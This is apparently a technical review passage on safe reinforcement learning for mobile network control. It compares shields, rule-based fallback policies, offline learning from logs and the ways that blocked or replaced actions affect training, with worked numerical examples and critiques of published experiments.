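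An engineer first chooses a rule. Software then builds a simplified model from the controller's training in a simulator. It keeps only the measures that the rule mentions, sorts their values into a few ranges, and estimates how likely each action is to move a cell from one combination of ranges to another. The software also turns the rule into an automaton, which tracks whether a sequence of states satisfies or breaks the rule. It combines the model and the automaton to search for paths that end in a violation. The shield blocks an action if its estimated probability of leading to a violation is at least 10%. In the transmit-power example, using 20 watts when the neighbouring cell is busy might lead to poor signal quality there in 12% of cases. The shield would block 20 watts in that state and allow it in others.

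Nikou and colleagues tested the shield on a simulated city network with 21 cells and 2,000 users. Under a rule about coverage and signal quality, the shield raised the share of safe states from 76% to 81.6%. The total reward rose by 68.5%, plausibly because it also depends on coverage and quality. Under another rule, the number of unsafe states fell from 994 to 639, so almost two thirds remained.

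The 10% threshold explains part of this. If each action carries an independent risk of 9%, the shield allows all of them, and the chance of at least one violation in ten actions is about 61%. Engineers can lower the threshold, but a search through the model's paths can only prove things about the model, which comes from a simulator and leaves out most of what the network measures. Nikou and colleagues had not yet assessed how much this simplification reduces accuracy, and they left guarantees based on confidence in the model to future work.

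The rule also has to express what the engineer means. Nikou and colleagues describe one of their rules as "antenna never overshoots", meaning that its signal never reaches far beyond its own cell, but the formula they print requires only that the antenna is not overshooting at some point in the future. A shield built from that formula would let the antenna overshoot for hours, as long as it could stop later. A rule can also be so strict that every available action would break it. The engineer then has to relax it, which Nikou and colleagues did by trial and error.

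Earlier shields for antenna tilt avoided formal rules and compared the controller with trusted baseline policies.

### Replaying decisions that worked

Some service targets depend so much on current conditions that engineers cannot set a fixed limit or build a good model. *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes DeRAN, which relies partly on past successes instead. DeRAN translates a trained neural controller's behaviour into formulas or if-then rules that engineers can read. These imitate the controller but do not guarantee that each action is feasible, so DeRAN adds a two-stage shield.

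Rule correction handles limits that engineers can write as formulas. Each rule tests for a violation and repairs it, for example by clamping a value, rescaling shares that add up to more than 100%, or rounding to the nearest permitted setting. Replay handles targets such as delay and throughput. A small neural network, trained on logs, estimates the risk that the corrected action will lead to poor service over the next few steps. If the risk exceeds a threshold, DeRAN instead searches a store of earlier decisions that kept service within the operator's tolerance and repeats the one made in the most similar conditions.

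For example, rule correction reduces a proposed 25 watts to 20. The risk estimate is high because the neighbouring cell is filling up, so DeRAN uses 17 watts, which worked on an earlier evening with similar demand and load.

Lu and colleagues tested DeRAN on an indoor 5G network with several cells, commercial radio units and 14 smartphones. In one task, the software decided every half second how to divide radio capacity among three slices. Each version completed five runs of 10,000 decisions.

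| Version | Reward relative to the original controller | Users below throughput target | Users above delay target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original neural controller | 100% | 7.4% | 1.5% |
| DeRAN with both stages | 78% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| DeRAN without rule correction | 76% | 12.0% | 5.9% |
| DeRAN without replay | 75% | 6.8% | 10.7% |
| DeRAN without either | 62% | 17.6% | 15.8% |

Both stages help, but rule correction matters more for throughput and replay matters more for delay. In a second task, which moved phones between cells, replay cut the 99th-percentile delay across decisions from 265 to 135 milliseconds, compared with 172 milliseconds for the original controller.

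The comparison with the original controller is less clear. Without the shield, the readable version had more than twice as many throughput failures as the controller it imitated, so the shield was partly correcting problems introduced by the translation. Lu and colleagues did not report results for the original controller behind the same shield. They also froze the readable policy during the tests on real phones, so the results do not show how the shield handles a policy that is still learning.

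Replay depends on past decisions working again in similar conditions. DeRAN measures similarity with a few summary figures, such as the load on each slice, so two situations can look alike but differ in something those figures omit. The design also sets no maximum distance for a match, so during an unprecedented crowd it would repeat the decision from the nearest stored case, however different that case was. It doesn't send the old decision through rule correction again, which matters if a limit has changed since. If the risk estimator misses a danger, replay never starts.

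### Learning the safe set from the network

Engineers can also have software learn the safe set. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026) do this in *Causal Online Learning of Safe Regions in Cloud Radio Access Networks* for networks that run much of their base-station processing as software on shared servers. They call a setting *u* safe if the network meets its requirements with probability at least *δ* when the controller chooses *u*.

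Logs alone can give a misleading estimate of this probability. For example, if engineers raised the transmit power only on busy days, high power would coincide with poor service in the logs even if the crowds caused the poor service. Hammar and colleagues therefore start with a causal graph, a map of which variables influence which others. Their graph has 220 variables and 367 links, drawn from engineers' knowledge of the network. The software combines the graph with logs to estimate the effects of settings before deliberately trying any.

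It then fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each setting an estimated probability of success *m*(*u*) and a margin of uncertainty *κ*(*u*). The safe set contains the settings that pass even after the software subtracts the margin:

*m*(*u*) − *κ*(*u*) ≥ *δ*

The software tries the setting in this set with the greatest uncertainty relative to the cost of testing it. It then updates the model with the result, assuming that similar settings have similar effects. Suppose *δ* is 0.8. At 19 watts the estimate is 0.92 with a margin of 0.10, so 19 watts is just inside the safe set. At 20 watts the estimate is 0.90 with a margin of 0.15, so the shield blocks it. A few successful trials at 19 watts also reduce the uncertainty about 20 watts. Once the margin at 20 watts falls to 0.08, that setting enters the safe set, before the software has tried it.

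Hammar and colleagues ran the method on a software-only 5G testbed with four base stations and virtual radio links. In one test, it learned how much computing power the base stations needed to keep throughput above 5 megabits per second while power consumption stayed below 95 watts. In the other, it learned how large a difference in load should trigger a handover between neighbouring cells, with jitter (the variation in packet delay) limited to 3.75 milliseconds.

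The paper reports that the method learns up to ten times more efficiently than the best existing ones. The testbed experiments, however, compared it with a version of the same method that did not start from the logs and causal graph, and the tenfold gain appeared only in the handover test. In the computing test, starting from the logs and graph made little difference because the logs covered only 0.6 to 1.0 processor cores, while the permitted range was 0.3 to 3.

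The logs in the handover test came from 168 hours in which the researchers had already varied the setting across its whole range. The low number of unsafe trials does not include any failures during those hours. An operator whose old rules kept a setting fixed would start with much less evidence.

A separate simulation compared Hammar and colleagues' method with two established algorithms for constrained reinforcement learning. Their method needed about six unsafe trials to map the safe set, while each of the other two needed more than 60,000 to settle on a policy. However, they acknowledge that the two algorithms had a different goal, which was to find one good policy rather than to map every safe setting.

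The paper proves that, with a chosen confidence *α*, the learned set contains only safe settings, meaning those that meet the requirements with probability at least *δ*. The testbed used *δ* = 0.8 and *α* = 0.7, so a "safe" setting may break the requirements one time in five, and the learned set may have a 30% chance of including a setting that does worse. The proof assumes that samples are independent, that conditions don't change, and that the settings' effect is smooth enough for the statistical model to capture.

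Mobile traffic rarely stays constant. When Hammar and colleagues let the load grow during the simulation, the number of unsafe trials rose from about 6 to 20, and the learned set shrank to a quarter of its former size, partly because fewer settings were truly safe. Their results table lists the same guarantee for this case, even though growing load breaks the assumption that conditions stay the same.

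They suggest that an operator could prevent all unsafe trials by choosing *α* = 1, although learning would be slower. In their formula, however, the margin grows without limit as *α* approaches 1, so no setting would pass and learning would stop.

### When learning means crossing the edge

Brorholt and colleagues study shields that estimate the risk of a sequence of actions. Their shield allows an action if the probability of staying safe for the next *h* steps, assuming the best choices afterwards, is at least 1 − *θ*. In most tests, *θ* was 0.05 and *h* was 100. If no action passes, the shield allows actions within one percentage point of the safest.

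The software has a list of the states that can follow each action but not their probabilities. It counts how often each state follows each action and calculates a range for each probability, which narrows as the counts grow. For example, the risk of cutting off users at 10 watts might lie between 10% and 30%, when the operator accepts up to 20%. A cautious shield uses the 30% figure and blocks 10 watts, while an optimistic one uses the 10% figure and allows it. With more evidence, the range might shrink to between 12% and 18%, and both shields would then allow 10 watts. In the experiments, the software recalculated the shield after every 1,000 training runs.

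A cautious shield makes that evidence hard to gather. It blocks untried actions as well as those known to be dangerous, because the worst case looks bad for both. While an action is blocked, no new counts arrive and the range doesn't narrow. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the learner's random actions bypass the shield. At each step, the learner had a 5% chance of choosing at random from all actions, including blocked ones. When they restricted these choices to the safe set, the learner generally stopped discovering new actions once it had one acceptable route. In two of the five test environments, it missed better routes as a result.

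Hammar and colleagues' method assumes that similar settings behave similarly, so a trial at 19 watts also provides information about 20. This lets the method widen its safe set by testing only settings already in it. Brorholt and colleagues estimate each action in each state separately, so trials at 19 watts would reveal nothing about 20. Even with Hammar and colleagues' assumption, if 10 to 20 watts were safe, 21 to 25 unsafe and 26 to 30 safe again, a learner that stayed inside its safe set would probably never find the upper range. The assumption would also make good results at 19 watts misleading if service collapsed suddenly at 20.

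Brorholt and colleagues tested the adaptive shield in five small simulations, none of them of a wireless network. In one, a craft earns rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well and must not crash into it. Without a shield, the final policy was unsafe in 99.2% of runs. With the adaptive shield, it was unsafe in about 4%, but the average reward fell from 30.35 to 8.27. A shield given the true probabilities from the start was about as safe, with 4.5% of runs unsafe, and the average reward was 19.86. Incomplete knowledge of the environment therefore accounted for more than half of the lost reward.

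How far ahead the shield looks can matter even more. In another environment, the learner chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a small risk at each of 100 steps. When the shield looked 75 steps ahead or fewer, the learner took the risky road and 40.1% of runs were unsafe. When it looked 100 steps ahead, the learner took the safe road and no runs were unsafe. A network shield that checks only the next 15 minutes could miss harm that builds up over a day. The shield also doesn't count risk the learner has already taken, so, like other step-by-step checks, it cannot enforce a limit on an average.

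Random actions that bypass the shield would be hard to justify on a live network. In a network of 10,000 cells like the one described earlier, 48,000 random actions a day would go unchecked. An operator could set outer limits that exploration may never cross, such as a 10-watt minimum to protect coverage, and let only the learned limits inside them widen. The outer limits would protect against the worst outcomes that engineers can foresee but, like the load limit on cell sleep, would prevent the system from gathering evidence about what happens beyond them.

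Hammar and colleagues point out that their method can also run its trials on a digital twin, a copy of the network in software or on test equipment, where failed trials harm no customers. But the resulting safe set is based on the twin, so the operator still has to find out whether 20 watts has the same effect on the real network.

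## Learning beside a trusted fallback policy

Most operators already have a policy that runs the network acceptably, which many papers call the baseline. It may waste power or capacity, but engineers know its faults. A new controller can learn to imitate the baseline before it handles live traffic, instead of starting from nothing. Engineers can also compare the controller's proposals with the baseline's and return control to the baseline when the learned behaviour looks unsafe.

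### Ericsson's antenna-tilt shields

Researchers at Ericsson tested early versions of this idea on antenna tilt in 2020. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Architecture for Antenna Tilt Optimisation* (Aumayr, Feghhi and colleagues, 2020) defines an action as safe if it does at least as well as one chosen by a policy with acceptable performance. In the paper's simulated city of 21 cells and 2,000 users, the controller could tilt each antenna up one step, down one step or not at all. The trusted policy was a set of rules already in use for antenna tilt.

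In one version, the controller and the rules each propose an antenna tilt for the same cell. A neural network trained on earlier tilt changes predicts the coverage, capacity and signal quality under each proposal, and the shield carries out the one with the better forecast.

Without the shield, the controller at first performed much worse than the rules and had a much higher risk of poor coverage. With the shield, its performance was close to theirs from the start and soon slightly better. A predictor trained on data from a real network performed about as well as one trained on simulated data, although the controller itself ran only in the simulator. The predictor is the weak point. It looks only one step ahead, and Aumayr and colleagues acknowledge that it becomes less accurate on unfamiliar data, which the controller encounters as it explores.

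Another version hands over control gradually. For each decision, the shield follows the rules with probability *k* and the controller with probability 1 − *k*. The value of *k* starts close to 1. At regular intervals, the software compares the average reward of the latest episodes with that of the episodes just before them. If the reward has not fallen, it lowers *k* by a fixed amount *d*:

*k* ← max(0, *k* − *d*)

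Aumayr and colleagues chose *d* = 0.1 and compared two episodes with the previous two, so the controller needed about ten successful comparisons to gain full control. In the simulation, the network followed the rules while the controller was weak and outperformed them as the controller improved.

However, this formula compares the network with its own recent past, not with the rules. If the controller learns nothing and the reward merely fluctuates, the later average will still be at least as high about half the time, so *k* will reach zero after roughly 20 comparisons, or 40 episodes. Since *k* can only fall, the rules would not regain control if the controller later got worse. An operator would need to compare the controller with the rules and allow *k* to rise again.

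### Learning from the old policy's logs

A second Ericsson study, *Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vannella, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2020), avoided live exploration altogether by deriving a new tilt policy from logs of the old one. Actions the old policy rarely took have few records in the logs, so they may look good by luck.

Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping (SPIBB) counts how often each action was recorded in each state. If the count is below a threshold *N*, the new policy takes that action with the same probability as the old one. The new policy can choose freely only among actions recorded at least *N* times.

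Suppose the logs contain 400 decisions for one state. The old policy tilted the antenna up 40 times, tilted it down 120 times and left it alone 240 times. With *N* = 100, tilting up has too few records, so the new policy keeps the old policy's 10% rate for that action and gives the remaining 90% to whichever of the other two has the higher estimated value. With *N* = 300, no action has enough records, so the new policy copies the old one. With *N* = 0, the method becomes ordinary Q-learning without protection.

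In practice, two network states are rarely identical, so the software has to count similar ones. The formula Vannella and colleagues print for this adds up the distances between the current state and the recorded ones, which gives unfamiliar states a higher count than familiar ones. This may be a misprint, but software that followed it would rely on the data most heavily in the states where it had the least data.

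The method was tested in a simulator, starting from either rules from a real network or a neural controller whose training had been stopped early. A reward closer to zero is better, and the best policy found scored −0.141.

| Starting policy | Average reward before SPIBB | Average reward after SPIBB |
|---|---|---|
| Rules from a real network | −0.219 | −0.151 |
| Partly trained neural controller | −0.327 | −0.278 |

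SPIBB closed about 87% of the gap to the best policy when it started from the rules. It closed about 26% when it started from the weaker controller, and the result was still worse than the plain rules. SPIBB is designed to improve on its starting policy, but the improved policy may still not be good enough to use. The results were also sensitive to *N*, especially with the rules. Vannella and colleagues suggest this is because the rules nearly always gave the same action in a given state, so the logs contained few alternatives.

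Ericsson has since applied offline learning to the settings that decide when a phone moves between cells. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobility Robustness Optimization*, Alizadeh, Giovanidis and colleagues (2025) report results up to 7% better than the existing rules, with no further exploration. Engineers can also use the same logs to train policies for different goals.

### OnSlicing: imitation, then live learning

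*OnSlicing* (Liu, Choi and Han, 2021) combines imitation, live learning and a fallback policy. Each slice has its own controller, which decides how much radio capacity, transport bandwidth, processing power and memory the slice receives. The controller is trained to use as little of these resources as possible without breaking the SLA.

A slice's shortfall in each interval is the fraction of its required performance that it fails to deliver. If a video slice needs 30 frames per second and delivers 20, the shortfall is 1 − 20/30, or about 0.33. The average shortfall over a day of 96 intervals may not exceed 5%, so each slice's shortfalls may add up to at most 4.8 a day.

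The fallback is a set of rules. The researchers created it by testing each slice on a small testbed to find which settings mattered most, then searching for the smallest allocation that met the service target at each traffic level.

Before live learning begins, the controller learns to imitate these rules. The researchers record the states the rules encounter and the actions they take, then train the controller to minimize the squared difference between its actions and theirs. It therefore starts out performing roughly like the rules, including their high use of resources. In a separate test, a controller that learned from scratch used more resources than the rules and violated the SLA more often until about the 20th training epoch. Its violation rate at times exceeded 30%.

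The OnSlicing controller then learns on the running network. It uses proximal policy optimization, an on-policy method that limits how much each update can change the policy, and adds a penalty for poor service through the Lagrangian method. These measures make violations less likely, but exploration can still cause them.

### When the fallback takes over

A second neural network estimates how much cost the fallback would add if it ran the slice for the rest of the day. It produces an average estimate *μ* and a standard deviation *σ*, which measures its uncertainty. The fallback takes over when

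cost so far + *μ* + *βσ* ≥ *TC*

Here *T* is the number of intervals in the day, *C* is the permitted average cost and *β* sets the safety margin. A larger *β* makes the fallback take over earlier. The estimate covers the fallback's cost, not the controller's, because the fallback runs for the rest of the day once it takes over. The rule is meant to leave enough of the allowance for this.

Suppose a video slice has accumulated a cost of 3.6 after 60 intervals. The fallback's estimated cost for the remaining 36 is 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and *β* is 2. The total is

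3.6 + 0.7 + 2 × 0.2 = 4.7

This is below 4.8, so the controller continues. In the next interval, it saves too much capacity and the video drops to 21 frames per second, which costs 0.3. The fallback's estimated cost for the remaining 35 intervals is now 0.68, and the total is

3.9 + 0.68 + 2 × 0.2 = 4.98

The fallback takes over until the end of the day. If its estimate is right, the day ends with a cost of 4.58, within the limit. Without the safety margin, the total would have been 4.58 at the moment of decision, and the controller would have continued. If the system had waited for the cost itself to reach 4.8, the fallback could not have kept the day within the limit.

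Because the rule counts past costs, it can protect a limit on an average, but it offers no hard guarantee. A complete failure in one interval adds 1 to the cost. If the controller had caused such a failure when the cost was 3.6, the cost would have risen to 4.6, and even the fallback would probably have exceeded the limit.

After a switch to the fallback, OnSlicing learns only from the part of the day that the controller ran, because mixing data from two policies would distort its on-policy learning. It estimates the reward that the controller would have earned in the rest of the day.

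### What the OnSlicing testbed showed

Liu and colleagues tested the system on 4G and 5G radio equipment with three smartphones in a cage that blocked outside signals. The three slices carried augmented reality, high-definition video and remote control of devices. Traffic followed patterns from base stations in the Italian province of Trento, scaled to the size of the testbed. Each simulated quarter of an hour took five seconds.

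The researchers compared different versions of the switch while the controller was learning:

| Version | Average resource use | SLA violations |
|---|---|---|
| Switch based on the fallback's predicted cost | 29.07% | 0.06% |
| Switch only after the cost exceeds the limit | 30.81% | 0.33% |
| No fallback | 29.64% | 2.94% |
| Switch with a badly disturbed prediction | 52.91% | 1.03% |

Even switching late to the fallback prevented most violations, and prediction prevented most of the rest. Adding the fallback didn't increase resource use. After learning, OnSlicing used 20.19% of resources and the rules used 52.18%, and neither broke the SLA. An adapted version of OnRL, an earlier system that learns on a live network, used 23.08% and had a violation rate of 15.40%.

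The saving of about 61% relative to the rules would have been smaller if the rules had been less wasteful. Liu and colleagues write that OnSlicing always performs better than the rules. That is true of average resource use in their tests, but OnSlicing had a few violations during learning, while the rules had none.

In the test with a disturbed prediction, the researchers added large random errors to the estimated cost. Resource use returned to about the rules' level, which suggests that the fallback was in control most of the time. A single false alarm gives the fallback control for the rest of the day. If each interval had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the learning controller would have less than a 1% chance of completing all 96. A poor predictor thus removes most of the benefit of learning without restoring the rules' safety record, since violations were more frequent than with no prediction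 at all. Liu and colleagues do not explain this increase. The errors may have caused it by also delaying some necessary switches.

Besides the fallback, a separate module served as a guardrail. When the slices together requested more capacity than the network had, it adjusted their requests in a way meant to preserve service. Simply scaling the requests down reduced resource use from 20.2% to 18.2% but raised violations from zero to 3.66%, so enforcing the capacity limit was not enough to protect customers.

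The accelerated clock makes learning look faster than it would be in practice. The controllers usually settled within 100 epochs of 1,000 decisions each. Making 100,000 decisions takes about six days at one every five seconds, but nearly three years at one every 15 minutes if they all come from a single slice. Liu and colleagues expect learning to take weeks or months, and traffic may change considerably in that time. They suggest that controllers could learn faster by sharing what they have learned.

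### Training offline with a shield

An operator can avoid live exploration by finishing the training before deployment. *Enabling Safety-Critical Wireless Communications via Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes this approach for a group of drones that serve as flying base stations. Each drone learns in a simulator where to move, which channels to use and how strongly to transmit. In operation, a shield uses the drones' reported positions to check each move. If a move would bring a drone too close to another, the shield makes that drone hover and stop transmitting.

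The shield also helped during simulated training. The controllers reached full reliability for the safety messages between drones by episode 2,000, compared with about 4,000 without the shield, and throughput settled at 55 megabits per second instead of 48. The shield apparently let the controllers spend more of their training on useful situations by steering them away from dangerous ones.

The paper acknowledges that a simulator may leave out air resistance or brief radio interference, and relies on the shield to correct unsafe actions without retraining. This protects against collisions but does not improve the policy. If a new building blocks a route, the controller may keep proposing the same unsafe move, and the shield will stop the drone each time. OnSlicing could learn a better response from live traffic, but with occasional violations.

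### Later systems that learn online

Nagib, Abou-Zeid and Hassanein (2025), in *SafeSlice*, argue that training before deployment is not enough, because a controller must still adjust to differences between the simulator and the real network, and may make thousands of poor decisions before it adapts. Their controller therefore keeps updating its policy while a shield checks each allocation it proposes. A model predicts the delay the allocation would cause, and if that delay exceeds the limit, the shield replaces the allocation with the nearest one predicted to meet it.

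SafeSlice has no separate fallback policy. Nagib and colleagues object that OnSlicing's rules require a search that is too slow for real-time use. Search time matters more for SafeSlice, which decides every 100 milliseconds, than for OnSlicing, which is designed for 15-minute intervals and can search in advance. But without a fallback, SafeSlice also needs a rule for when no allocation passes the check, and the published algorithm does not specify one.

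In simulations with real virtual-reality traffic, SafeSlice reduced breaches of the delay limit by up to 93.24% compared with other learning methods. It did worse with a limit of 5 milliseconds than with one of 10. The model's typical prediction error was 4.42 milliseconds, nearly as large as the stricter limit.

Another way to reduce the risk is to give the controller less to learn. *A Proof of Concept Resource Management Scheme for Augmented Reality Applications* (2025) proposes an online method that can find a good policy quickly because it considers only a few combinations of states and actions. The paper proposes this instead of a neural network trained in a simulator because simulators represent radio conditions poorly and neural networks are unreliable in situations they weren't trained on.

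*SlicePlanner* (Al-Chaab, Younis and Pompili, 2026) uses the previous configuration as the fallback. The software predicts the effect of a change and checks it against the SLA and rules derived from past data. After making the change, it waits ten seconds and measures the result. If service has not improved, or has worsened for another slice, it restores the old settings. It records successes and failures for use in later decisions, but does not retrain a policy on the live network.

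In simulation, the full system had a delay violation rate of 5.2% for the broadband slice and 6.8% for the low-delay slice. Without the check after each change, these rates rose to 8.9% and 11.2%. Al-Chaab and colleagues also tested SlicePlanner over the air in a laboratory with two commercial 5G devices, and it had less packet loss and more stable delay than the alternatives. Restoring the old settings limits how long harm lasts, but users may still get ten seconds of poor service before the software reacts.

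None of these experiments took place on a commercial network, although vendors and operators may have run unpublished trials. *Mobile Network Control with a World Model* (2026) comes closer to live conditions. It tested the full control loop of a cell-sleep controller in simulation and used data from a live network to assess the controller's choices, but it did not apply those choices to the network and leaves live control to future work. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* advises training and testing controllers in simulators and testbeds before they reach a production network.

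### When the fallback is outdated or unsafe

All these designs depend on the fallback being acceptable when the controller fails. Suppose a stadium opens and OnSlicing's rule-based fallback can no longer handle the traffic. The fallback's predicted cost for a full day rises to 5, above the allowance of 4.8. The switch rule then gives the fallback control of the slice at the start of the day, even though the fallback will probably break the SLA. The controller might have kept the day's cost to 2, but the switch rule never estimates the controller's future cost.

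The controller also stops learning while the fallback runs, because OnSlicing discards data from the fallback. As the fallback rules get worse, the network uses them more, even if the controller could do better. An operator could prevent this by estimating future violations under both policies and choosing the policy with fewer. If neither can meet the limit, an engineer has to add capacity or lower the service guarantee. In one 4G test by Liu and colleagues, the violation rate was 0.66% because the radio link lacked the bandwidth for peak traffic.

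The opposite error is switching too late, which happens when the rules have become worse but the predictor does not yet reflect the change and underestimates their future cost. OnSlicing updates the predictor as new data arrive, but unfamiliar situations still cause mistakes. Liu and colleagues show one case in which the video slice's service dropped suddenly and the fallback took over slightly too late.

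Old logs create a similar problem for SPIBB. An action with 150 records looks well tested even if all of them date from before the stadium opened. Engineers would have to remove outdated records or give them less weight. SPIBB would then copy the old policy more often, which helps little if that policy no longer works.

A fallback can also perform well on average but poorly in particular places. In Vannella and colleagues' simulation, the rules had a better average reward than the partly trained controller, but their worst cell scored −0.626, compared with −0.527 for the controller's. Aumayr and colleagues therefore allow several fallbacks, each of which may be safe only in some areas or conditions. Their shield predicts the result of each proposal and picks the best, but it still needs at least one acceptable proposal.

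Even a simple emergency action may be safe for only a short time. A drone that hovers avoids a collision, but it keeps draining its battery, and the people below lose service when it stops transmitting. If a cell is asleep, the emergency action might be to wake every cell in the area. This would restore coverage, but the operator would have to check that the power supply could support them all.

SlicePlanner checks whether the rules it uses to screen changes are outdated, but it doesn't check the fallback itself. It counts how often recent measurements contradict those rules. In the simulation, contradictions in three of the last ten intervals triggered an update of the records, controlled trials of new settings and a new set of rules. An operator could test a fallback policy in a similar way by comparing its predicted and actual results whenever it runs. But if the controller works well,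 the fallback may hardly ever run, so the operator would have to test it deliberately. With OnSlicing, each test would mean going back to rules that use more than twice the resources.

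## How blocked and replaced actions change what a system learns

OnSlicing discards the data from the hours when its fallback policy runs a slice. A shield usually overrides a single decision instead of taking control for the rest of the day, so the controller's training history mixes its own actions with the shield's. What the controller learns from that history depends on how the software records the overridden decisions.

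### Four records of one blocked shutdown

A training record contains a state, an action, a reward and the next state. When a shield replaces an action, engineers must decide which action the software stores and whether to adjust the reward. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) distinguish four options in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*: storing the proposed action with the result, the executed action with the result, the proposed action with a penalty, or both the penalized proposal and the executed action.

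Suppose a cell has 8% load on a Friday evening, above the 5% limit for sleep. The controller estimates the value of sleep at 0.5 and the value of staying awake at 0.1, so it proposes sleep. The shield keeps the cell awake, which saves no energy and slows no users, so the reward is 0. The controller moves an estimate halfway towards each new result (*α* = 0.5) and ignores later effects. The penalty for a blocked proposal is 0.2.

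| Record | What the software stores | New estimate for sleep | New estimate for awake | If the shield keeps blocking sleep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Sleep, reward 0 | 0.25 | 0.10 | Both estimates approach 0, and neither action looks better |
| Executed action | Awake, reward 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 | The controller proposes sleep every time |
| Proposed action with penalty | Sleep, reward −0.2 | 0.15 | 0.10 | The controller stops proposing sleep after the second block |
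| Both | Sleep, reward −0.2, and awake, reward 0 | 0.15 | 0.05 | The controller stops proposing sleep after the second block |

The cell never slept, so none of these records contains the result of sleep at 8% load. If an engineer then raised the limit to 10%, a controller trained on executed actions would put the cell to sleep at once, relying on an untested estimate. A controller trained with penalties would keep the cell awake until it happened to try sleep while exploring, even if sleep at 8% were harmless and saved energy every night.

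The executed-action record also causes a problem in Q-learning, which values a state by its highest-valued action. The untested 0.5 for sleep would raise the estimated value of the controller's action a quarter of an hour earlier, even though the shield will never allow the shutdown. For masking, Krasowski and colleagues describe a remedy in which the update uses the highest value among the allowed actions only. In the example, it would use 0.05 instead of 0.5. Masking also makes the first two records identical, because the controller can only propose actions that the shield allows.

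Executed actions suit off-policy methods better than on-policy ones, because a replacement chosen by the shield does not come from the controller's current policy.

### When different proposals have the same result

Sleep is a yes-or-no choice, but a setting such as transmit power can take many values. This raises a further problem, because many different proposals can lead to the same executed action. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

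Suppose a shield caps a cell's power at 40 dBm (10 watts). Under the same conditions, the controller proposes 42, 45 and then 50 dBm. The cell transmits at 40 each time, and the reward is always 6. If the best setting is 37 dBm, with a reward of 7, the controller should lower its proposals, but it can't learn this from three identical rewards. Small changes around 45 don't help either, because the shield reduces both 44 and 46 to 40 and the reward is still 6.

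A penalty that grows with the size of the correction restores the signal for which way to adjust the proposals. With a penalty of 0.1 times the squared distance from the cap, the three proposals score 5.6, 3.5 and −4, so the score rises as proposals get closer to the cap. A fixed penalty of 1 would give all three a score of 5. Proposing 40 itself scores 6, but the controller can learn that this is better only when a proposal lands at or below the cap. In earlier studies that Markgraf and colleagues review, proportional penalties often worked better than either fixed penalties or no penalty.

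When an action has several settings, aliasing hides the effects of some changes to a proposal but not others. For the two cells that share a 30-watt supply, projection turns proposals of 20 and 16 watts into 17 and 13. It does the same to 22 and 18, and to 25 and 21, so the controller learns nothing about whether to lower the total. It can still learn how to divide the 30 watts, because projection turns 22 and 14 into 19 and 11.

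### Is the shield part of the network or part of the policy?

When setting up the learning problem, engineers can treat a projection shield as part of the environment or as the last step of the policy. In the first case, the controller learns what happens when it proposes 45 dBm. In the second, the algorithm calculates how the shield turns each proposal into an executed action and learns the value of the executed action. Markgraf and colleagues compared the two approaches mathematically and in experiments.

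Their analysis concerns actor-critic methods, which train two models together. The actor, with parameters *θ*, proposes an action *a* = *π*(*s*), and the critic estimates its value *Q*(*s*,*a*). For an actor that always proposes the same action in a given state, each update follows

∇*J* = E[∇*π*(*s*) · ∇*Q*(*s*,*a*)]

where *J* is the expected reward. The first factor is how the proposal changes with *θ*, and the second is how the estimated value changes with the action.

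If the shield belongs to the environment, the critic rates proposals. An accurate critic gives 42, 45 and 50 dBm the same value, so the second factor is zero and the actor stays where it is. If the shield belongs to the policy, the critic rates only executed actions and may know perfectly well that 39 is better than 40. The algorithm then has to trace the effect of *θ* through the shield, *Φ*:

∇*π*′(*s*) = ∇*Φ*(*s*,*a*) · ∇*π*(*s*)

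Here *π*′ is the shielded policy. Raising a proposal from 45 to 46 leaves the executed power at 40, so ∇*Φ* is zero, which makes the whole update zero.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the two approaches have the same best achievable result when the shield's safe set is convex, meaning it has no gaps or dents. If an algorithm combines an actor that picks actions at random from a learned distribution with a critic that estimates the value of states instead of actions, both approaches produce exactly the same sequence of updates.

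When the actor is deterministic and the critic values actions, aliasing does more damage if the projection is inside the policy, because the projection itself removes the slope the actor would follow. If the projection is in the environment, the slope depends on the critic. A real critic is only approximate, and its errors can leave a slight slope, so the actor may learn better from an inaccurate critic than from a perfect one.

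Markgraf and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, balancing a four-rotor drone, steering a point around obstacles, and managing a building's temperature and electricity costs. Each result comes from seven training runs. With a deterministic algorithm and no correction for aliasing, the environment version did clearly better than the policy version on every task except the pendulum, where the two were close. Several runs of the policy version never settled on a good policy.

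They then added corrections to both versions. The environment version received a penalty in its reward, proportional to the squared size of each change to the action. The policy version received either an immediate penalty for the distance between the proposed and executed actions, or a second critic that estimates all future penalties. On each task, at least one of the two corrected policy versions matched or beat the corrected environment version, but the policy approach took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. The main comparison shows only the best of four penalty weights for each method. On the pendulum task, a heavy penalty made the environment version much worse, so an operator would have to spend some effort finding a good weight.

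The obstacle task is probably the closest to energy saving in a network. Its best route passes right beside the obstacles, just as the cheapest way to run a network is often at the service limit. With the algorithm that picks actions at random, every correction slightly lowered the reward on this task, whereas penalties helped on the other three. A penalty for touching the limit can push a controller further from it than the operator wants.

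Masking and treating the shield as part of the policy both require access to the controller's internals, which a closed product may not allow. Treating the shield as part of the environment works without that access.

### Which record worked best

The benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues is older and simpler, but it compared the records directly. They ran five learning algorithms, ten times each, on two balancing tasks, a pendulum and a drone that moves in a vertical plane. One shield replaced each unsafe action with a random safe one, another projected it to the nearest safe one, and a third masked unsafe actions. All three prevented every violation. The unshielded controllers kept breaking the safety rules even after their performance levelled off.

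On the drone task, recording the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, whether the shield used replacement or projection. It also beat the average of the unshielded controllers, and a fixed penalty was enough. The two records that contain the executed action gave better results than recording the proposed action without a penalty when the shield used projection, but worse results when it used replacement.

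Krasowski and colleagues suggest that this is because projection moves an action only as far as necessary, so the executed action is one the controller might have chosen itself. A random replacement can be far from anything the current policy would do, which distorts learning, especially in on-policy methods. They recommend using the penalty where possible, and learning from executed actions only with off-policy methods.

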